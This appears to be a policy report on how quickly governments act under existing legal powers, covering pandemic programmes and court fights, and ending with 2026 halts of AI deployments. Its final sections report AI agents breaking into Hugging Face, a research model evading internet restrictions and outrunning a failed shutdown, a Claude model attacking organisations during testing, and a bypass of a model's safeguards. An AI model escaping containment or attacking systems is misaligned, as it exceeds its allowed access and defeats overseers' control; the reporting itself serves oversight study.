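The Paycheck Protection Program is the clearest exception to the idea that new schemes are slow. It offered small businesses loans that the government would write off if they spent enough of the money on wages. Banks took the first applications on 3 April, seven days after President Trump signed the CARES Act, which created the program.

Congress had built the Paycheck Protection Program on the existing loan guarantees of the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small firms, and banks already knew how to lend under them. By 8 August, lenders had made more than 5.2 million loans worth over $525 billion, about a hundred times what Main Street had lent by mid-November. Both programmes relied on banks and on money from the same law. But the government guaranteed each Paycheck Protection loan in full, while Main Street's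 lenders shared the risk and had to judge whether each borrower could recover from the pandemic. Congress spared Paycheck Protection lenders much of this slow work by having taxpayers bear the risk.

The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for hospital patients in Britain, also started quickly. According to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, it enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted their detailed plan for the study. The trial was new, but an existing national clinical research network supported it, and it eventually ran in 176 hospitals. It began with existing drugs, such as the steroid dexamethasone.

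Even with a network supporting them, front-line hospitals had little capacity for research, so the designers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this approach to a heart attack trial of the 1980s. Doctors used simple entry criteria and did not have to hide from patients which treatment they were getting. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients had joined by 8 June. On 16 June, 89 days after the first enrolment, the researchers announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help breathing.

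In both exceptions, an already functioning organisation took on a new task. The CDC's test was the opposite case, with the legal power ready but not the production line. Having an organisation that can carry out the task seems to matter as much as having legal authority. But these examples can't show that authority is unimportant, since officials had it or quickly obtained it in nearly all of them. South Korea's difficulties in 2015 show what can happen when authority is missing.

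### The slowest-missing-input rule

The waits in the invented sick-pay grant followed a rule that also fits these comparisons. Let D be the decision time, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the number of days needed to obtain each missing input. For inputs that people can work on at once:

total time = D + the largest of t₁, t₂, …

For inputs that each have to wait for the one before:

total time = D + t₁ + t₂ + …

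Suppose a health ministry takes 6 days to decide on mass testing. Getting approved kits then takes 20 days, getting trained laboratory staff takes 12, and arranging a courier contract takes 5. If the ministry starts on all three at once, testing begins after 6 + 20 = 26 days.

Now suppose that staff can train only on approved kits, and that the courier company will not negotiate until the laboratories are ready. Testing then begins after 6 + 20 + 12 + 5 = 43 days. Many real tasks fall between these extremes, and the delay depends on the longest chain of dependent steps. If only the training has to wait for the kits, that chain takes 32 days and testing begins after 6 + 32 = 38 days.

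Speeding up the slowest input helps only until another one becomes the slowest. If the ministry does everything at once, getting its kits in 8 days instead of 20 saves only 8 days, because the training still takes 12.

Legal authority is unusual because other inputs often depend on it. An agency generally cannot spend money or sign contracts until it has the power to do so, so any wait for that power tends to lengthen the whole response by the same amount. A late contract may add no delay if something else takes longer. This may be why existing powers look so important in the pandemic's timelines, even though they were not enough by themselves.

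South Korea shortened the process by preparing test kits and laboratories at the same time. It approved the first kit 7 days after inviting applications, and the laboratories were ready after 10 days. If recruiting and training the laboratories had taken the full 10 days and had started only after the approval, the process would have taken 17 days.

The American kits add a complication, because an input helps only once it works. Suppose a supplier's kits have a 30% chance of failing and a replacement takes 20 days. The average extra delay is 0.3 × 20 = 6 days, although the actual delay is either 0 or 20 days. With three such suppliers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, if their failures are independent. If they all buy from the same contaminated source, the extra suppliers give much less protection.

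The rule also has a weakness, because after any delay somebody can point to a missing input and call it the cause. It makes a prediction only if a forecaster lists the inputs in advance and estimates how long each will take. A forecaster who had checked only whether a scheme or agency existed would have been badly wrong about both the asset-backed securities scheme and the CDC's test kits.

### Political will, difficulty and scale

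Urgency is a more plausible explanation for the difference in speed than how much governments cared about each scheme. The Treasury had promised Main Street $75 billion, as much as it promised the two corporate bond schemes together, so low priority does not explain Main Street's delay very well. Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, notes that the first schemes were meant to stabilise financial markets in March, while later ones dealt with longer-term credit. Officials probably hurried more during the panic. By the time the Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility opened in late June, large companies could borrow elsewhere, so some of its 98-day delay may reflect a lack of need.

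Priorities also affect whether an organisation gets the resources it needs. Some CDC employees told auditors that other parts of the agency had not helped the coronavirus laboratory because they were trying to "keep their own teams together". The agency had the staff, but managers did not release them. In South Korea, the memory of MERS probably made officials more determined as well as better prepared, and comparing the country with the United States cannot separate the two effects.

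The most serious rival explanation is that the slower programs were harder to carry out. The Federal Reserve's fastest schemes lent to financial firms against assets it could value, while the Main Street Lending Program required banks to assess ordinary companies during a pandemic. The best evidence that experience matters apart from difficulty comes from tasks that a government repeated. In 2020, South Korea expanded testing six times as fast as in 2016, and the IRS sent relief payments 61 days sooner than in 2008, although neither task had become much easier in itself.

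Difficulty and missing inputs partly overlap as explanations, because a task is often difficult when people lack a technique or an organisation for it. But preparation cannot remove all of the difficulty. For example, even a vaccine trial with experienced staff has to wait for participants to become infected.

Scale explains less of the difference than the other factors do. The Paycheck Protection Program made about 10,000 times as many loans as the Main Street Lending Program, yet it started much sooner. Scale slows a program more when each extra case needs human judgement, as a Main Street loan did, than when an existing system can repeat the same operation.

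All of this evidence comes from a handful of well-documented cases, most of them American. They are fairly good evidence that preparation saves time, but they don't show how many days a given piece of preparation would save on a different task.

### When an announcement is enough

The Federal Reserve announced on 23 March that it would buy corporate bonds, and the first of its two schemes opened 50 days later. Corporate borrowing recovered well before then. US companies issued more than $300 billion of bonds in April, compared with $105 billion in April 2019, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission. The scheme for buying newly issued bonds had made no purchases by mid-November.

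The announcement could work because much of the problem was fear about what other investors would do. In a panic, an investor may refuse to buy a sound company's bond because they might not be able to resell it, or because the company could fail if other lenders also refuse. Each refusal gives others more reason to worry. A credible promise to buy up to $750 billion of bonds and loans breaks this cycle. Investors who trust that they can sell later can start buying again, and then hardly anyone needs to sell to the promised buyer.

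Investors had reason to believe the promise because the Federal Reserve had used the same emergency power in 2008 and the Treasury had agreed to absorb losses. *Federal Reserve Independence* (Clarida, 2021), a speech by the central bank's vice chair at the time, lists attention to announcement effects among the lessons of the 2008 crisis. The recovery had other causes too. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero and was buying government bonds on a huge scale, and the CARES Act became law four days after the announcement. GAO says the effect of the bond schemes is hard to isolate, although some studies suggest that both the announcements and the purchases helped.

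The Congressional Oversight Commission found less evidence of benefits for smaller businesses and for state and local governments. Small firms generally can't sell bonds, so they depend on banks, and banks were still tightening their standards for small-business loans in the summer, months after the Main Street announcement. A restaurant with no customers also needs money to pay its staff, whatever investors expect. Similarly, officials can't find out who is infected just by announcing a test, or stop a virus or a running computer program just by promising to act.

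Even in financial markets, the method has a drawback. Alex Wolman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, told Sablik that investors may borrow too much in the long run if they expect a rescue.

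## When were existing powers used late, too broadly or unlawfully?

Throughout January and February 2020, ministers in England had the power to restrict gatherings. The law blog obiterj (2025) notes that this power came from Part 2A of the 1984 public health act, which the government later relied on for the lockdown. On 10 February the health secretary used Part 2A to make regulations that let officials isolate individuals who might be infected. The government evidently knew about the power, but did not use it to keep the whole population at home until late March.

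Even when a power already exists, someone has to decide to use it. Officials can also use an old power for purposes its drafters never had in mind, or keep using it long after the original reason has weakened.

### The weeks before England's lockdown

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, found that the threat should have been clear by the end of January 2020, according to the BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided*. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, called February "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*. Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, and the committee did not meet during the February school holiday, according to *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025).

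Also on 2 March, a committee of government scientists wrote that up to four-fifths of the population could catch the virus and that one in a hundred might die. In a country of nearly 70 million people, that meant more than 500,000 deaths, a total the scientists did not state. The next day Johnson joked about still shaking hands with everyone, according to *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*, a Reuters investigation republished by Dawn.

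By 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March and told them to stay at home on 23 March. The decision time varies about fivefold depending on which warning it is measured from.

| Possible first credible warning | Days until the decision on 23 March |
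|---|---|
| 31 January: the threat should have been clear, in the inquiry's view | 52 |
| 2 March: the scientists' written assessment | 21 |
| 13 March: officials knew they had badly underestimated cases | 10 |

Even on the shortest count, the decision took more than three times as long as bringing the regulations into force.

The inquiry gives several reasons for the delay. Britain was testing too few people to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department had wrongly assured ministers that the country was well prepared. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown. Ministers were also reluctant to challenge their scientific advisers. Hancock, the health secretary, told a parliamentary inquiry that this had made it hard to push for testing people without symptoms as early as 28 January (Medical Xpress, 2021).

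Similar delays occurred in the autumn, when the governments had far more tests, better data and the experience of one lockdown, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. Hallett found that a short lockdown in September might have shortened England's second national lockdown, which began on 5 November, or even made it unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and started a two-week lockdown 18 days later. Scotland acted faster, with strict local measures, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

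Repetition made delivery much faster for South Korea's testing programme and the American relief payments, but it did little to speed up decisions in Britain in 2020. The inquiry does credit all four UK governments with having learned by the spring of 2021, when they postponed lifting restrictions because of the Delta variant.

### How many deaths would an earlier lockdown have prevented?

The inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. A week could matter this much because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every four days, for example, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4.

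The percentage came from a model by researchers at Imperial College London, and the inquiry used it to calculate the number of deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the inquiry's presentation of the result on two grounds in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The inquiry's summary said modelling had "established" the reduction, which overstated its certainty. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial epidemiologist who gave the evidence, that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for both sets of measures, and the effect of the legal order alone could be much smaller.

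In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded the first point. He replied to the second that the published research had not made this assumption clear and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The regulator had not disputed that finding. But the reply does not really answer the criticism, because a reader of the summary would still credit the lockdown with preventing deaths that the earlier advice might have prevented.

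Other critics reject the estimate altogether. UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study in the journal *Health Economics* that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. The average is fairly weak evidence about one week of very fast growth. The second study is harder to dismiss, although governments that expected a bad outbreak may have acted sooner, which would hide some of the benefit of acting early. Gavi's *Did COVID lockdowns work* points to New Zealand, which locked down before its first death and had few afterwards, while Britain locked down almost two weeks after its first. But New Zealand is also a remote island country, so the comparison is weak. Econofact reports mixed evidence on whether the orders themselves changed behaviour, since many people were already staying at home.

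Acting a week earlier would probably have saved many lives, but the number is very uncertain. Part of the benefit would have come from giving advice sooner, which the government needed no legal power to do.

### Copying other countries

Governments that don't act on the first warning may be waiting to see what others do. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as closing schools and workplaces. It compares how each country's own situation, including its political system, and what other countries had already done influenced the timing.

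The team found that governments followed other governments' lead. Stronger democracies were slower to act, other things being equal, but more sensitive to other countries' decisions. One plausible reason is that governments that must justify themselves to voters and a parliament can defend a drastic measure more easily once their neighbours have adopted it.

The design can't fully distinguish governments copying one another from governments reacting to the same news. In early March, every European government could see hospitals in northern Italy filling up, and several might have closed their schools in the same week without copying one another. Still, the result fits the British timeline, in which ministers had alarming forecasts for weeks before they acted. It also suggests that the first government to act has the hardest decision, because it has no one to follow.

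### The Title 42 border order

The CDC issued the American border order known as Title 42 on 20 March 2020, and it took effect the same day. The order relied on section 362 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which lets health officials suspend the entry of people from a country with a dangerous infectious disease. The order is named after the part of the US legal code that contains the Act.

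The order applied mainly to people who reached the land borders without valid travel documents. Border agents could expel them quickly, whether or not they were infected, and usually without the normal chance to apply for asylum. US citizens, permanent residents and people with valid papers were exempt. Travel documents don't show whether someone is infected, so the order sorted people much more by immigration status than by risk of infection. The virus was also already spreading widely inside the United States. Agents carried out more than 2.5 million expulsions, many of people who had tried to cross more than once.

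Ending the order was much slower. On 1 April 2022, with vaccines and tests widely available, the CDC announced that it would end the order on 23 May. Three days before it was due to end, a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the change because the CDC had not asked for public comments first. The CDC had not done so before issuing the order either, since the law makes an exception for emergencies. In November another judge ruled that the order was unlawful, partly because the CDC had not properly considered less harmful alternatives. The Supreme Court then kept the order in place while it considered whether a group of states could step in to defend it. Those states were mainly worried about a rise in border crossings, and Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the border crisis was not a COVID crisis.

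Title 42 ended on 11 May 2023, when the federal public health emergency expired. It had lasted 1,147 days, 405 of them after the CDC decided to end it. The courts caused part of the delay, but by then the order also had supporters who valued it for reasons unrelated to disease.

### The eviction moratorium

The CDC used section 361 of the same 1944 Act to ban landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. Congress had passed a narrower ban in March 2020, which expired after 120 days. The CDC's ban took effect on 4 September 2020. The agency reasoned that evicted people would move in with relatives or into shelters, where the virus spreads easily, and that some would carry it into other states.

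Landlords and estate agents sued on 20 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. U.S. Dep't of Health and Human Services*. The dispute was about how to read two sentences. The first lets health officials make the rules they judge necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The second lists examples, such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination, and ends with "other measures". Officials can do almost anything if the first sentence stands alone, but only things similar to the examples if the second sentence limits it.

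In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the US Supreme Court's majority took the narrower view of the CDC's power. The statute's examples all deal directly with infected people, animals or objects, while an eviction affects the spread of disease only through a chain of later events. The majority added that even if the wording were unclear, Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency a power of vast economic and political significance, a rule lawyers call the major questions doctrine. The CDC's eviction ban covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The judges also asked whether the CDC's reading would let it order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

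Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented. They pointed out that the Act allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does, and that health officials had stopped evictions during an influenza outbreak in 1920. In December 2020, Congress had extended the CDC's ban by a month. Lower courts had split on the question, so the CDC's reading was at least arguable when it acted.

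The Supreme Court stopped the CDC's eviction ban on 26 August 2021, 356 days after it began. The ban had lapsed for a few days at the start of that month. A lower court had ruled against it after 243 days but suspended its own ruling during the appeal, so the ban stayed in force for most of the remaining 113 days. The Supreme Court's decision ended enforcement but did not finally settle whether the ban was lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium*.

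A measure that courts later block can still do much of what its makers wanted. While discussing a new version of the eviction ban, President Biden said the time needed for litigation would probably help the government pay out $45 billion in rent support, according to The Habitat Group.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had much less time. On 5 November 2021 it published a rule requiring employers with at least 100 workers to mandate vaccination or let unvaccinated staff take a weekly test and wear a mask instead. OSHA used a 1970 power that lets it issue emergency standards without the usual consultation when workers face a "grave danger" from a new hazard.

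An appeals court suspended OSHA's vaccination and testing rule after one day. Another court revived it on 17 December, and the US Department of Labor (2021) then said OSHA would not penalise employers before 10 January, or before 9 February for failing to test. The Supreme Court suspended the rule again on 13 January, so OSHA could issue penalties for only about three days, and never for failing to test. OSHA withdrew the rule on 26 January in *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2022).

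The Court's reasoning resembled that in the eviction decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022). Congress had authorised OSHA to set workplace safety standards, but the majority saw a rule for about 84 million employees as a general public health measure, because people can catch the virus at home or at a sports event as easily as at work. The dissenting justices replied that the law covers grave dangers to workers and does not require those dangers to exist only at work. The majority accepted that OSHA could protect people whose jobs carried a special risk, such as laboratory researchers or staff in very crowded workplaces. A narrower rule might well have survived, although it would have covered far fewer people.

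### The case for acting early and broadly

Officials who wait for certainty may lose the chance to prevent most of the harm. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this argument to Medical Xpress, saying that decision-makers should deliberate about what to do when a problem is urgent and certainty is out of reach. The argument is easy to state as a formula. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is better on average when

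p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If waiting would cost nine times as much as a false alarm, acting makes sense at any probability above 10%.

Breyer's dissent applied similar reasoning to the eviction ban. Landlords could recover some of their lost rent from more than $46 billion in public support, but deaths were irreversible. The landlords had argued earlier that falling case numbers removed the reason for the ban. By August there were about 150,000 new cases a day, which Breyer took as a warning that judges could know little about the pandemic's future.

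The majority answered that an emergency does not create a power that Congress never granted. Congress had known for several weeks that extending the ban would almost certainly require a new law, but had not passed one. The argument also has a practical limit, because the harm from a false alarm, C, grows with every month that a measure stays in force. If C triples in the example above while L stays the same, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The formula therefore supports acting early much more strongly than it supports keeping Title 42 in force for a third year. An expiry date would keep more of the benefit of acting early. The inquiry recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on how ministers use them.

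### Three predictions about fast measures

These cases suggest three predictions about any measure that officials can take quickly under an existing power, such as the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

In an AI crisis, officials will tend to wait to use an existing power until something makes inaction hard to defend, such as an indisputable figure or a similar decision by another government. Unless they have agreed in advance what should trigger its use, deciding to use the power will usually take longer than carrying out the decision. This prediction would be wrong if governments regularly acted on early expert warnings alone.

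A measure issued quickly under an old law will also have that law's scope, even where that scope fits the new problem badly. Title 42 sorted people by their documents because it was a border power, and OSHA could reach people only through their employers. In the UK, each of the four nations largely controls its own health law, so using that law meant four sets of rules despite constant travel between the nations. Hallett found that relying on it had made rapid action possible but had also led to fragmented decisions, less parliamentary scrutiny and public confusion.

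The last prediction, that courts will settle a measure's legality after it has taken effect, is less likely to hold when the measure gives people weeks to prepare. A court suspended the vaccine-or-test rule within a day, before employers had to comply. But England's Court of Appeal took until December 2020, about eight months after the lockdown regulations came into force, to confirm that the 1984 Act allowed them. The eviction ban lasted almost a year, and Title 42 ended before the Supreme Court had ruled on whether it was lawful. An order that takes effect at once and lasts only a few weeks may well be over before any final ruling.

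## How fast can a government halt an AI deployment?

In June 2026, the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline less than five hours after ordering restrictions on them. Lifting the restrictions took 18 days. The Commerce Department used export controls, which legally limit the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

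Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked most requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

### From the warning to the shutdown

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event | Time since the order |
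|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | – |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials | – |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | – |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives | 0 |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 days |
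| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 days |

Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud provider, told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still up when the deadline passed.

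The Commerce Department's letter came at 5:21 p.m. The best evidence of when it took effect comes from the blog of Simon Willison (2026), a software developer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59.

The decision therefore took about a day, and delivery took 4 hours and 38 minutes, at least for this one user. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, also says the talks lasted around 24 hours. If the 1 p.m. ultimatum counts as the decision, delivery took nine hours.

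Officials had also probably done some of their thinking about export controls before Amazon called. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that they had threatened Anthropic with such controls about two weeks earlier, after a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party got access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

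### A familiar letter for a new purpose

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

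It is less clear whether the law allowed this letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two new legal claims in it. The first is that an AI model itself is controlled technology, whereas the department's earlier rules had covered only model weights. The second is that access over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

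A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls lasted 18 days, which left a court little time to rule. As with the CDC's eviction ban, officials relied on a power they could use immediately but had stretched far beyond its usual purpose.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It did not bar American citizens. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore comply only by shutting out all its customers.

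Anthropic could not have identified every foreign user by checking passports at login. Greenberg Traurig points out that many businesses build the models into their own software, so a request may come from a foreign employee or contractor whom Anthropic never deals with directly. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic and its customers might have built a way to identify these users.

The government does not seem to have wanted to preserve access for Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline and called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

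The officials worried that people could get around the model's safeguards, which an American could do as easily as a foreigner. They used a law about foreigners because it was the one they had. The order achieved its wider aim only because Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality. If a company could check, the same order might leave a model running for every American user.

### The dispute over the order

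Officials complained mainly about how Anthropic responded to the warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" and the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. A White House official said the government used export controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours". Another official accused Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing that a bypass was possible.

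In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected to both the process and the evidence. It said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also said it had tested the safeguards with the US government and others before the release. By its account, the government had approved the release, although that approval came before officials knew about Amazon's finding.

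The published technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company later reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's research. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had chosen to show Moussouris the report. The government says it made its own assessment, and Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that officials disclosed no specific national security finding.

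The officials still had a reasonable argument for caution. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. One official told Axios that other models did not reach the level at which the government saw a threat, so a weakness that is minor in them might be serious in Fable 5. In one afternoon, officials could not rule out a more serious bypass, and waiting might have done great harm. A false alarm would also do great harm, because Anthropic had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, which reduced that harm.

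Both sides' complaints can be true. A company can be right that a flaw is minor and still fail to convince officials who have no agreed way to judge how serious it is.

### What the 18 days were spent on

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington after the shutdown, and the Commerce Department arranged to meet three of the company's senior technical staff on Monday 15 June. According to a US official, the company hoped to prove it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency both judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. The company made further changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, worked with government specialists to go line by line through how the models behave under stress.

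The main technical product of this work was a new classifier that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one exempting selected organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among the beneficiaries, including some that run and defend critical infrastructure. The halt had therefore denied a defensive tool to some of the people it was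 meant to protect for 14 days. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it a day after Commerce lifted the controls.

Axios gives the order of these steps but not how long each took, so it's hard to tell whether the engineering or the approvals caused most of the delay. On 12 June, Anthropic still had to train and test a new safeguard, and the government still had to decide what would count as safe enough. The government's decision may have been the harder part. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a flaw, and proposed drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Without a standard, Anthropic could finish only by satisfying several agencies in turn.

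The original letter had needed no approval from other departments, but withdrawing it involved the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Treasury and at least two White House offices. One source told Axios that Washington had moved faster and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem. Legislators have given little thought to how a halt should be lifted. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and that none fully explains when it may start again.

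### GPT-5.6 and the delay by request

The government used a different method with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no American AI company had received such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed. It opened the model to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*) on 26 June and released it to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

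CAISI tested the model in the meantime, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had then cleared the model, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That is formally correct, because the 2 June executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement.

But the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company did not prefer restricted launches as a long-term approach. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so fear of a similar order was probably not its only reason to agree.

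This was strictly a delay rather than a halt, because the public did not yet have the model. It was much easier to carry out because OpenAI had no customers to disconnect and no business had built its software around GPT-5.6. If officials can learn enough about a model before its launch, requesting a delay then causes less disruption than ordering a halt three days after launch.

### How quickly a company can stop its own models

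OpenAI also stopped some of its own work in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused the most capable models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold.

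The August announcement also set a deadline for future incidents. If automatic monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September a research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule appears to allow, before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes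 AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI has since built a faster control. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure covers only delivery time. In September, a person took up to 18 minutes to acknowledge the problem, and a failed control caused the rest of the delay. A 35-second stop would have saved most of those two and a half hours if somebody had used it promptly and it had worked. Because the earlier control failed, OpenAI has good reason to test the new one regularly.

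These stops mostly involved research systems, not models that customers were using. They still suggest that the technical part of a halt can take minutes or less when a company controls the machines and wants to stop. Anthropic's four and a half hours probably included time to read the letter, consult lawyers and call Lutnick. A government would therefore probably gain little by asking for faster shutdown mechanisms, unless the danger develops within minutes.

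### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected failures and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. That month, The Next Web reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, the closest of these powers to a halt.

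OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. The Commission sent them requests for information that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal investigations could open within weeks or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

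By then, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure and 124 since the Commission gained its powers. Doubt about the law may be one reason for the delay. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Officials could still argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. The Commission also lacked information, including whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

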